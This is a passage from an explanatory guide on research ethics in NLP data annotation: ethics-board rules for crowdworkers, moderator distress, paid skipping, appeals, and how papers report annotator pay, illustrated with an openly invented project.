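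Shmueli and colleagues doubt that labels can be clearly separated from information about the workers who provide them. Labels for emotion may reveal a worker's mood, and labels for hate speech may reveal political leanings. They cite University of Washington guidance that questions about what people think usually count as questions about those people. Review boards also disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues found that Whittier College's board may exclude interviews about things or policies, such as the cafeteria menu, while Loyola University's includes any project that surveys people and presents the results publicly.

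The table applies the definition to three tasks.

| Task | Probably not human-subjects research | Clearly human-subjects research | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on | The team uses the tags only to train a program | The team tests which instructions make workers more accurate | The team uses workers' recorded times to drop the fastest |
| Rating how offensive a text is | No case is safe to assume | The team analyses how ratings vary with age or politics | The ratings only train a filter, but each is also a personal opinion |
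| Writing stories | The stories serve only as training text | The team studies what the stories reveal about their writers | The stories contain facts about the writers' lives that nobody plans to analyse |

Kaushik and colleagues' argument is convincing for tagging, where a researcher and a crowdworker should give the same answer. It is weaker for offensiveness, because a team recruits Nigerian annotators when it wants answers that differ from those its own members would give. These annotators contribute more than labor, since replacing them with the researchers would change the data.

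Clause (ii) can cover even the taggers. Shmueli and colleagues argue that a worker ID is identifiable private information, because the platform links it to the worker's name, email address and bank account, and that a team that obtains IDs must therefore go to its board. But the requester cannot see those details. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who the person is. Researchers could often do that by putting a Mechanical Turk ID into a search engine, but they may not be able to on a platform whose IDs appear nowhere else. Federal agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, so whether a worker ID qualifies may also change as software gets better at matching records.

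### A loophole

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a way around review. One team collects stories from crowdworkers, trains a model on them and publishes the stories with a random code for each writer. This team may not need review because it has not analysed the writers. A second team downloads the file and studies the writers. It may not need review either, because it has never interacted with them and does not have their names. A single team doing both steps would have needed review.

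This has happened with harmless data. Several groups released question-answering datasets with anonymised worker codes, and Geva and colleagues later used them to train models that could predict which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to clause (i), so that anyone publishing data that others could use to study the workers would need approval first. They also suggest that boards review a series of related studies together, since a single team could split its project in two.

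Their proposal would still leave out people who label disturbing texts purely as training data. Kaushik and colleagues say that labour and workplace safety law should protect these workers, but such laws hardly cover crowdworkers. Under the present rules, a project may have a worker read a thousand death threats without the ethics review it would need to ask her five questions about her sleep. Treating every crowdworker as a human subject would close that gap, but Shmueli and colleagues warn that it could discourage university research, especially where ethics boards are slow, without affecting companies.

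### When to ask, and what to do without a board

A university researcher should consult the board before collecting any data if the project will study the annotators, record their demographics, store their IDs or email addresses, or publish each annotator's answers separately. The researcher should also consult the board if the content is disturbing, because the fast-track procedure is for research of no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or a routine examination, and repeated exposure to violent texts may exceed that.

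Most labelling projects will qualify for an exemption, for example because adults agreed in advance to a harmless task and the records do not identify them. But only the board, or an official the institution names, can grant an exemption. Researchers still need to ask if they pay the annotators or do not plan to publish. The University of Michigan lets students apply later for permission to use data they first collected for a class, but Winthrop University does not approve anything retroactively, so a student there may have to collect the data again.

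The politeness team has an easy decision, because it records its annotators' first languages and may compare their ratings.

A researcher without a board can ask a partner's university to review the project, or pay an independent board. The US rules allow an institution to rely on a board it does not run, provided that the two put the arrangement in writing. A company can set up its own board with an outsider in charge. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs content moderators, has one chaired by a researcher from an outside institution. If none of this is possible, the researcher can still work through the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1978 document behind the US rules:

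- Respect for persons: do annotators know what they are agreeing to, and can they refuse?
- Beneficence: are the benefits worth the risks to them?
- Justice: do the people who bear the risks share in the benefits?

It helps to write down the answers and show them to someone outside the project, ideally someone who has done this kind of work.

### How common distress is

Nearly all studies of distress are about content moderators. Their work resembles labelling harmful texts, but they usually do it for months or years, so their rates of distress probably overstate the risk to annotators on a short project.

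*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the cut-off for probable depression. Among the 90 who reported a trauma of the kind a PTSD diagnosis requires, the figure for probable PTSD was 47.8%.

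Questionnaires alone cannot establish a diagnosis, and in a smaller American study Gauthier and colleagues also used clinical interviews. They compared 19 moderators with 26 people in data labelling or technical support who did not expect to see disturbing content. Five moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. On the depression questionnaire, eight of the 26 comparison workers also scored above the cut-off. In the interviews, moderators still had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison workers and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though in groups this small that probably means six moderators and one comparison worker. The results suggest that labelling ordinary content is much safer, but more than half of both groups earned at least $90,000 a year, so they may not represent crowdworkers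 well.

People in distress may be more likely to answer surveys about distress. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. In their survey, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in an earlier anonymous online survey. The lower rate is still high, but the study had no comparison group from other jobs.

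### Reducing exposure

The surest protection is to keep disturbing material away from people who don't need to read it. Dementieva and colleagues used a language model to remove articles on sensitive topics from their Ukrainian news project before any crowdworker saw them. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, had a colleague check 3,300 test questions written by language models. The colleague, who had agreed to the task and did it as part of a normal job, held back 26 that might offend, so the outside raters on Prolific never saw them. Roemmele and Gordon received no complaints, but they had no unfiltered group to compare with.

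Filtering does not work when the disturbing texts are the subject of the research. If the politeness team removed every threat and slur, its dataset would have nothing at the rude end of the scale, so it keeps those messages and considers how to spread them across the annotation work.

The evidence on limiting exposure is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Weekly or monthly exposure was no worse than rarer exposure. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure per day did not predict the severity of PTSD or depression. Both findings could be true if seeing such content daily causes the harm and further hours that day add little. Gauthier and colleagues also adjusted their figures for how upsetting people's intrusive memories were.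 If exposure does harm by causing those memories, the adjustment would hide some of its effect.

Gauthier and colleagues still sensibly recommend daily limits, but nobody has established what the limit should be. It is also unclear whether a project should share the worst items among many annotators or give them to a few who are willing and well supported. The politeness team limits the work to two hours a day and spreads out the messages it knows to be abusive, so that no task of ten messages contains more than one.

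### Warnings and the right to skip

A warning has to come before a worker accepts the task, because afterwards she loses unpaid time by leaving. "May contain sensitive content" is too vague to help anyone decide. The team writes:

> Most of these messages are ordinary haggling. A few contain insults, threats or ethnic slurs. You can skip any message and we will still pay you for it. You can stop at any time and keep what you have earned. We will publish ratings under random codes, without names or worker IDs.

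Experiments have generally found that trigger warnings don't make disturbing material less upsetting. The reason to warn annotators is that they can then refuse the work.

Annotators need to be paid for messages they skip, or only those who can do without the money will be able to refuse. Each of the team's tasks has ten messages and pays $4.90 on submission. Without a skip button, an annotator who meets a threat in the eighth message must either rate it or give up $3.43 for the seven she has finished. If all 12 annotators skipped ten messages each, paying for the skips would cost $58.80. Someone could abuse the button, so the team will contact anyone who skips more than 25 messages and ask whether something is wrong before suspecting cheating. The team also decides against a bonus for finishing all 500 messages, because it would penalise people for stopping. There is little direct evidence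 on whether paid skipping reduces distress, but it makes consent more meaningful at very low cost.

To keep the promise about IDs, the team gives each annotator a random code and deletes the list linking codes to IDs once it has paid everyone. Scrambling the IDs with a standard formula would protect annotators less, because anyone with a list of real IDs could scramble them the same way and look for matches.

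### Counselling and support

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, meaning trauma from other people's suffering, but were no less distressed overall. An earlier survey, *Content moderator coping strategies*, found no link between using such services and either outcome. These studies cannot show that counselling fails, because moderators who seek help may have been worse off to begin with. In Spence and DeMarco's study, 60.6% of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, which is a reason to use counsellors who do not report to the employer.

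The evidence for training in coping skills is equally thin. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs who could attend a resilience programme during paid working time. Over about a year, their secondary traumatic stress barely changed (from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50), while burnout rose slightly. The study had no control group, only 131 people remained at the last measurement, and the researchers all work for TaskUs. Moderators who left because of the work would not appear in the final figures.

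In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper technique, imagining bulletproof glass, and found no evidence that it protected people. Requesters should be wary of mental exercises that cost them nothing and leave the work unchanged.

Support from other people looks more promising. Moderators in the coping strategies survey who turned to colleagues had lower distress, and Gauthier and colleagues found worse symptoms among those who had told fewer people about their job. People may also talk less because they are ill, so the cause could run either way. Still, a confidentiality agreement that stops annotators from discussing their work could do harm, and a requester can usually protect the data by restricting only what annotators say about the texts. Crowdworkers have no colleagues nearby, so the politeness team sets up an optional group chat. It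 also pays a counsellor in Lagos to be available by phone, since an American helpline would be of little use to someone there.

### Rejection and appeal

Rejecting work can itself harm workers, as it did the fictional Dana, who got no explanation and no pay. Many requesters reject answers that lose a majority vote, which regularly punishes workers who are right. If three workers each answer a yes-or-no item correctly 80% of the time, independently, they split two to one on 48% of items, and the dissenter is right in a fifth of those splits. Subjective items may have no wrong answer.

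Dementieva and colleagues let workers appeal rejections, and a person reviewed each appeal. Workers appealed fewer than 10% of rejections, which the researchers take as a sign that their quality control worked. It may be, but appealing also takes time. A worker whose rejected answer had already earned $0.15 for a useful comment stood to gain another $0.11, about four minutes' pay at the project's average rate. Anyone who expected the appeal to take longer had little reason to file one, except to protect their record. Paying for partly valid work reduces how much a worker loses from a mistaken rejection, even if she doesn't appeal.

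The politeness team already pays for every rating made in good faith, so an appeal matters mainly to an annotator it accuses of clicking at random. The team will send that person the ratings that raised the suspicion and allow a week for a reply. The Nigerian linguist, who has no part in the original decision, will read the reply and can overrule that decision.

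## Reporting annotators and their pay, and how well papers do it

When the politeness team's 12 annotators finish, the team knows what each of them earned, but everyone else has to rely on what the team publishes. The data statement still has a blank for annotators' actual earnings, and the conference where the team submits its paper has its own form with different questions.

### Six forms compared

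Data statements are voluntary. So are datasheets, the general form for datasets that Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, and CrowdWorkSheets, the questions that Díaz and colleagues wrote for crowdsourced annotation. But authors who submit to the main NLP conferences must fill in ACL Rolling Review's Responsible NLP checklist, and NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its own checklist.

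The sixth form is a file in Croissant, a standard format for dataset descriptions that software can read. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, require new datasets' authors to complete a set of "Responsible AI" fields in this file, and reviewers see a flag on submissions without them.

| Form | What authors report about annotators | What authors report about pay |
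|---|---|---|
| Data statement, Version 3 | Number, age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first languages, proficiency, training | How they set the rate, plus a link to documents on compensation |
| Datasheet | Who collected the data, such as students or crowdworkers | How they compensated these people, for example how much they paid crowdworkers |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Group statistics, how they chose annotators, whether backgrounds may have affected labels | The amount, and any pay standard they considered |
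| Responsible NLP checklist (May 2026) | Recruitment, basic demographic and geographic characteristics | The amount per task with bonuses, how they estimated the time, why the wage is fair |
| NeurIPS checklist | The instructions annotators received | Details of compensation |
| Croissant, Responsible AI fields (2024 vocabulary) | Demographics, annotations per item, platform | No dedicated field |

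The Responsible NLP checklist is the most thorough of the six on pay, and the only one with an explicit question about time. Readers need to know how long a task takes to turn 50 cents a task into an hourly wage. But the checklist covers the authors' estimate from before the work starts, and none of the forms has a question about effective hourly pay. The closest is Díaz and colleagues' model answer for their imaginary project, which gives $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets, a design limit of 15 minutes and a target of $25 an hour, and says the team verified the time while the job was running.

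The checklist is weaker on who the annotators are. Its question covers their demographic and geographic characteristics, but the guidance below it recommends a data statement describing "the author population that is the source of the data", meaning the people who wrote the texts. A researcher who follows this guidance literally could describe the people who wrote a set of tweets and leave out the people who labelled them.

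With Croissant, by contrast, a program could read thousands of files and compare annotators' demographics across datasets, which is close to what Bender and Friedman wanted for languages. It could not compare wages without interpreting prose, because authors who report pay do so in the free-text field on how they collected annotations or by linking to a section of the paper. NeurIPS's online form for these fields, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, has a section on the tasks a dataset was not designed for and the conditions under which it is likely to fail, which helps people who use the data more than people who labelled it.

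Authors must complete the Responsible NLP checklist, but they can comply fully without revealing what they paid annotators. They may answer "No" to any question if they give a reason, and ACL Rolling Review does not treat a "No" as grounds for rejection. It rejects papers without review when authors systematically leave out both the reason and the section where the information appears. A misleading "Yes" can also lead to rejection. This design is sensible because harsher rules would encourage people to invent answers.

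Checklist answers carry more weight now that they must be published with accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) made this a standing requirement, starting with that conference. Some earlier conferences, such as ACL 2023, had already published completed checklists.

### A good pay paragraph and a poor one

The politeness team can now fill in its blank. These figures are invented, like the rest of the project:

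> We recruited 12 annotators living in Nigeria through a crowdsourcing platform (name to be added). We paid US$0.49 for each message, whether rated or skipped, and rejected no work. We set this price to yield $15 an hour, based on a paid pilot with ten people in Nigeria (median 90 seconds a message) plus 30% for unpaid time. The platform recorded 150 hours of rating, and annotators reported 15 more hours of unpaid time. They earned $3,026 for these 165 hours, including $86 in bonuses for the three slowest. Median pay was $17.84 an hour (lowest $15.00, highest $29.70). These sums exclude platform fees. We also paid $7.50 to each annotator for half an hour of training and $1.25 to each of 40 applicants for a five-minute screening test. Nigeria's minimum wage is about $0.30 an hour, and we estimate a living wage in Lagos at $1.70.

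A separate sentence covers the two linguists, who co-wrote the paper and earned $50 an hour. Averaging their pay with the crowdworkers' would make the crowdworkers' pay look higher than it was.

A poor paragraph about the same project might read:

> We recruited annotators through an online platform and paid them fairly, at a rate well above the local minimum wage. Annotation cost $4,800 in total.

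The second paragraph contains no false statements, but it omits that the annotators live in Nigeria, where $1 an hour would also be well above the minimum wage.

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in the good paragraph. Paying 12 people $0.49 a message for 500 messages each comes to $2,940, and the bonuses bring this to $3,026. Dividing by 165 hours gives a mean of $18.34 an hour, which fits the median and the range. The reviewer can also rate ten of the messages herself using the team's guidelines. If she needs four minutes for each, the 90-second median looks doubtful, and at that speed the price per message works out to only $7.35 an hour. Once she knows the platform, she can look up its minimum rate.

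She cannot check that the team made the payments or that the annotators reported their unpaid time accurately. The team could help by releasing a 12-row table of each annotator's hours and earnings under a random code. These codes need to differ from those in the ratings file, or anyone could see which ratings came from the slowest reader, who may not want a former employer to know her reading speed.

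With the poor paragraph, she can only ask for more information. Her possible objections also depend on the venue. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* ask reviewers to judge by the ACL's own code of ethics rather than regional or national laws, because a paper may come from another country. A reviewer there would therefore have trouble objecting that pay fell below a legal minimum, but could object that the paper did not explain why the pay was adequate. NeurIPS includes the minimum hourly rate in its rules, though it is somewhat unclear from its texts whose country's minimum applies.

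### Why a total is not a wage

Readers can't work out the annotators' pay from the $4,800 in the poor paragraph, because that total also includes platform fees, the pilot, training and screening. Dividing it by the 6,000 ratings gives 80 cents each, or $32 an hour at 90 seconds a rating, but the annotators earned little more than half of that.

A real total can be just as hard to interpret, even in a paper about incomplete reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put the cost of labelling their 41 papers by hand at about €6,300. Their team had two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. According to the appendix, the professors contributed about 10 hours "in total", while the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall".

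If "each" refers to each person, ten people worked 50 hours each and the professors added 10, for a total of 510 hours at about €12 an hour. If it refers to each of the three groups, the total is 160 hours, at about €39 an hour. The first reading fits the grammar better, but the second is more consistent with the reported pay, because the team used the German Research Foundation's standard rates for academic staff, and €12 is below Germany's minimum wage of €13.90.

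Neither figure is a wage, because the standard rates estimate what staff cost their employer, which is more than they are paid. Stating the total hours and the salaries would have removed both ambiguities. Most papers that give only a total amount also omit the hours, so readers cannot calculate even a range.

### Shmueli and colleagues' count, 2015–2020

Of the 703 crowdsourcing papers that Shmueli and colleagues examined, 122 (17%) mentioned payment. Only 14 mentioned an ethics board.

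Shmueli and colleagues counted any mention of payment, whether a price per task, an hourly wage or a bare statement that the authors had paid ethically. Even the poor paragraph about the politeness project would have counted. Many of the 122 papers gave the cost per task or for the whole dataset but no hourly figure, apparently because their authors were thinking about what the data cost. The share that gave an hourly wage was therefore below 17%, though the researchers did not count it separately.

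Reporting improved from 7% of crowdsourcing papers in 2015 to 23% in 2020, with a dip to 13% in 2018. This rise came before either conference checklist existed.

### Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit, 2018–2025

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' broader audit, published in June 2026, covers students, experts and authors who label data as well as crowdworkers. It treats each annotation task separately because one paper may describe both a well-paid expert task and an undocumented crowdsourced one.

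The team drew up 26 categories of information, such as recruitment, training and compensation. The 41 papers covered 72 tasks, and at least two people coded each paper and settled their disagreements. The team then had six language models do the same coding and compared their answers with the human ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two humans working independently had matched each other 79.2% of the time. The team then used that model to extract information from 1,603 papers with 2,667 tasks.

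Overall, papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks. They reported training for only 18.7%, and published guidelines good enough to repeat the work for 34.1%. The pay figures fall into four groups:

| Pay information | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, with an amount | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Paid, no amount | 10.3% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
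| Unpaid ("free") | 9.0% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| No information | 62.5% | 36.7% | 44.1% |

The share of tasks with pay information is 55.9% if unpaid work counts as reported and 42.4% if it does not. Kunilovskaya and colleagues keep "free" separate from "not reported", so a task that authors did themselves counts as reported. That is reasonable when a paper states that its annotators were volunteers. But the researchers also instructed the model to infer "free" whenever authors labelled their own data, so some of the 360 "free" tasks come from papers that never mentioned pay.

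A fairer measure leaves these tasks out. Among the remaining 2,307 tasks, papers mentioned payment for 31% in the earlier period and 57% in the later one. Reporting clearly improved, however one treats unpaid authors.

Even the top row of the table overstates how often readers can learn an hourly wage, because the model was told to count any explicit sum as a specific rate, including a total such as "$500". By that rule, the poor paragraph's $4,800 might go in the same row as the good paragraph's median of $17.84 an hour. The share of tasks with a reported hourly wage must be below 27.9%, perhaps far below.

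Papers report even less about annotators' backgrounds. In 2022–2025 they gave annotators' ages for 7.3% of tasks (up from 0.8%), gender for 8.3% (up from 1.0%) and language proficiency for 26.2% (up from 17.6%). These increases are real. Reporting of education seems to have improved much more, from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the model was instructed to mark education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as highly expert. Such tasks could account for 708 of the 894 marked as reporting education in the later period, so the figure rose largely because more projects hired experts.

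### How far to trust the audit

The pay categories are among the more reliable. Two human coders agreed about whether a task was paid for 84.5% of tasks, and the model agreed with the final human answer for 81.2%. An error rate of almost one in five is still high when looking at a single paper, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues rightly ask readers to use the data for broad patterns and not to judge individual authors. The share of tasks with no pay information fell from 62.5% to 36.7%, and errors of that size could not easily produce such a drop unless the model made different mistakes on newer papers.

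How the team selected papers matters more. It searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing", "human evaluation" and "Prolific". Authors who mention annotation in an abstract probably describe it more carefully, so the team warns that its reporting rates may be too high. It also drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same conferences, of which 1,085 contained annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the gap averaged 5.2 percentage points and reached 18 in a few cases. The gaps went in both directions.

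This may explain part of the mismatch with the earlier count. Shmueli and colleagues found that 18% of crowdsourcing papers from 2018–2020 mentioned payment, while the newer audit found it mentioned for 28.5% of tasks from 2018–2021. The newer audit also counts salaried staff as paid, covers one more year, and counts tasks instead of papers, so joining the two series into a single trend would be a mistake.

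The model was also tested on easier papers than many it later had to code. The human coders began with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because they could not agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because it had too many complicated ones. The main sample included papers that were just as complicated, and nobody knows how accurately the model coded them.

### The 2022 checklist

ACL Rolling Review introduced the Responsible NLP checklist for its December 2021 deadline, and its *Arr Changes December* (2021) describes the checklist as "intended to inform and educate". If the checklist worked, papers from 2022 onwards should be better documented than we would expect from earlier improvement alone.

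Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested this by scoring each task on the share of applicable details that the paper reports. They then fitted a trend line to the scores from before 2022 and looked for a sudden jump in 2022 and a different slope afterwards. Scores rose steadily until 2021, stepped up slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The team found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

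The team considered whether the mix of papers could explain this. After 2022, many more papers used people to judge the output of language models, and these papers report less than those that build datasets. But scores levelled off at about the same time for both kinds of task, so the mix is not the whole explanation. The team suggests that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. The checklist was modelled on a NeurIPS one from 2021, a year when scores had already risen sharply for some kinds of task.

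The result is only weak evidence against the checklist. The rapid progress of 2018–2021 might have stopped even without it, since the easiest improvements come first. There is no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. LREC, a conference on language resources, might have served as one, but the team excluded it because researchers who publish there have always had different reporting habits. The start date is also unclear, because conferences adopted the new review system at different times. Scores at the three largest conferences moved closer together after 2022, which the team thinks may be an effect of the checklist.

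The score also reveals little about pay. Compensation is one of ten or more details, so a large improvement there would barely change the total. The scoring rules ignore the payment rate, so a paper with only the statement "we paid our annotators" gets the same credit as the politeness team's full paragraph. That team would lose credit for not recording its annotators' political orientation, which the score expects for subjective tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves caution against pressing authors to collect sensitive data they don't need. A high score therefore indicates thorough documentation, but is weak evidence that annotators were well paid or well protected.

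### How many datasets have a data statement

There seems to be no published count of data statements, and neither of the two audits includes one. McMillan-Major and Bender write that there was "significant interest and uptake" in the two years after the concept was published, but they give no number. The guide cites data statements for a corpus of simplified Basque texts and a corpus of German Sign Language, and the 2020 workshop produced drafts for 29 datasets.

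The newer audit allows a rough upper limit on how often papers reported annotators' ages, the first item under Annotator Demographic in a data statement. Its sample for 2022–2025 had 773 tasks whose purpose was to build a dataset or similar resource, and papers gave annotators' ages for 138 tasks of all kinds. Papers therefore reported ages for at most 18% of the dataset-building tasks. Some authors may have put the ages in a statement stored with the data, which the audit would have missed, and others may have written a statement but marked ages as unknown. Still, if data statements were routine, ages would appear in far more papers.

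### The 2026 that Bender and Friedman imagined

In 2018, Bender and Friedman wrote several short scenarios about how their idea of data statements might turn out. In the hopeful one, "Data Statement" is an expected heading in NLP papers by 2022, and funders use the statements to find neglected languages.

The other scenario is a warning. In it, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, proposes in 2026 to make data statements compulsory. In 2028 it adopts a standard with fixed fields and strict rules, so that software can compare datasets. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls abruptly, and fewer papers of any origin present new datasets. An investigation finds that conferences are rejecting papers from institutions new to the ACL because their statements are missing or inadequate, and that other researchers have stopped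 building datasets because they can reuse an old one and copy its statement. The ACL responds by offering mentors and considers relaxing the standard. Bender and Friedman offered this as a plausible danger, not a forecast, and concluded that the field should use data statements widely before standardising them.

In reality, data statements were optional as of May 2026. The Responsible NLP checklist listed them as one of four useful documentation tools, alongside datasheets and two kinds of summary card. The ACL required authors to answer the checklist's questions, but they could answer "No" to the one about annotators. This avoids the worst of the scenario, though it doesn't produce the comparable records that the imagined standard was meant to provide.

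NeurIPS has come closer to it with Croissant, whose fixed fields let software compare datasets. Vanschoren and colleagues seem to have anticipated some of the difficulty, since they offer an online editor and a program that checks files for missing fields. These tools resemble the help that arrived too late in the scenario, but a first-time author cannot get advice from them on how to describe annotators in Kano.

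It is too early to know how the Croissant rule affects submissions, but the softer ACL checklist does not seem to have discouraged new datasets. The audit's sample contains 329 resource-building tasks from 2018–2021 and 773 from 2022–2025. Their share fell only slightly, from 40.8% to 37.5%, while evaluations of language models grew. The other half of the warning, that researchers in under-represented regions would submit fewer papers, remains untested because the audit does not record where authors work or which languages they study. A lecturer in Kano whose university has no ethics board can explain this on the checklist, but nobody has published how often reviewers accept such explanations.

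### Whether disclosure raises pay

Authors who pay well have good reason to report their rates, while those who pay badly can write "fair compensation" or answer "No". The rates reported in papers are therefore probably higher than typical rates. If more papers report good wages after a rule takes effect, it may only be because more authors who already paid well have started to mention it.

Disclosure can still affect pay if authors expect it. The politeness team had promised readers a reason for its rate, so it needed one before it posted any task. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read the checklist early for much the same reason, and publishing the answers strengthens the incentive because colleagues and future annotators can see them. Published details also let readers calculate pay themselves. They can work out that the Ukrainian news project paid $1.72 an hour only because its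 researchers published both the price and the average time.

This effect is weaker because many authors first read the checklist closely when they submit, after the annotators have finished. They could still send bonuses to people they had underpaid, but authors with a deadline that evening will usually write a sentence explaining why the rate was adequate, because that is much quicker.

Researchers also seem to face little penalty for disclosing low pay. One group reported paying undergraduates $5 an hour to check AI tutors, and another reported paying Indian annotators about $4.40 a day. Both explained their rates by citing local conditions. Disclosure did not raise the wages, but it does let readers disagree with the researchers.

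Disclosure rules could have the unwanted effect of encouraging authors to label data themselves, since they would then have no pay to justify. The share of tasks with authors as annotators rose after 2021, though distrust of crowdworkers and demand for expertise are likelier causes than the checklist. Still, a form that covers only paid participants does not protect a doctoral student who labels data without pay.

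Nobody has measured whether wages rose after the checklists came in, but there is enough data for a first attempt. The model in the 2026 audit had to quote the text behind every specific payment it found, and it found such payments for 744 tasks. Someone could convert these to hourly rates where the papers allow it, adjust for inflation and for where the annotators lived, and compare papers from before and after 2022. The extraction cost €8,300 for 1,995 papers, about €4 each, so conferences could afford to repeat it every year. A rise in reported rates would not show whether pay also rose in the 44.1% of tasks with no pay information. Finding that out would mean asking the annotators or the platforms that paid them.
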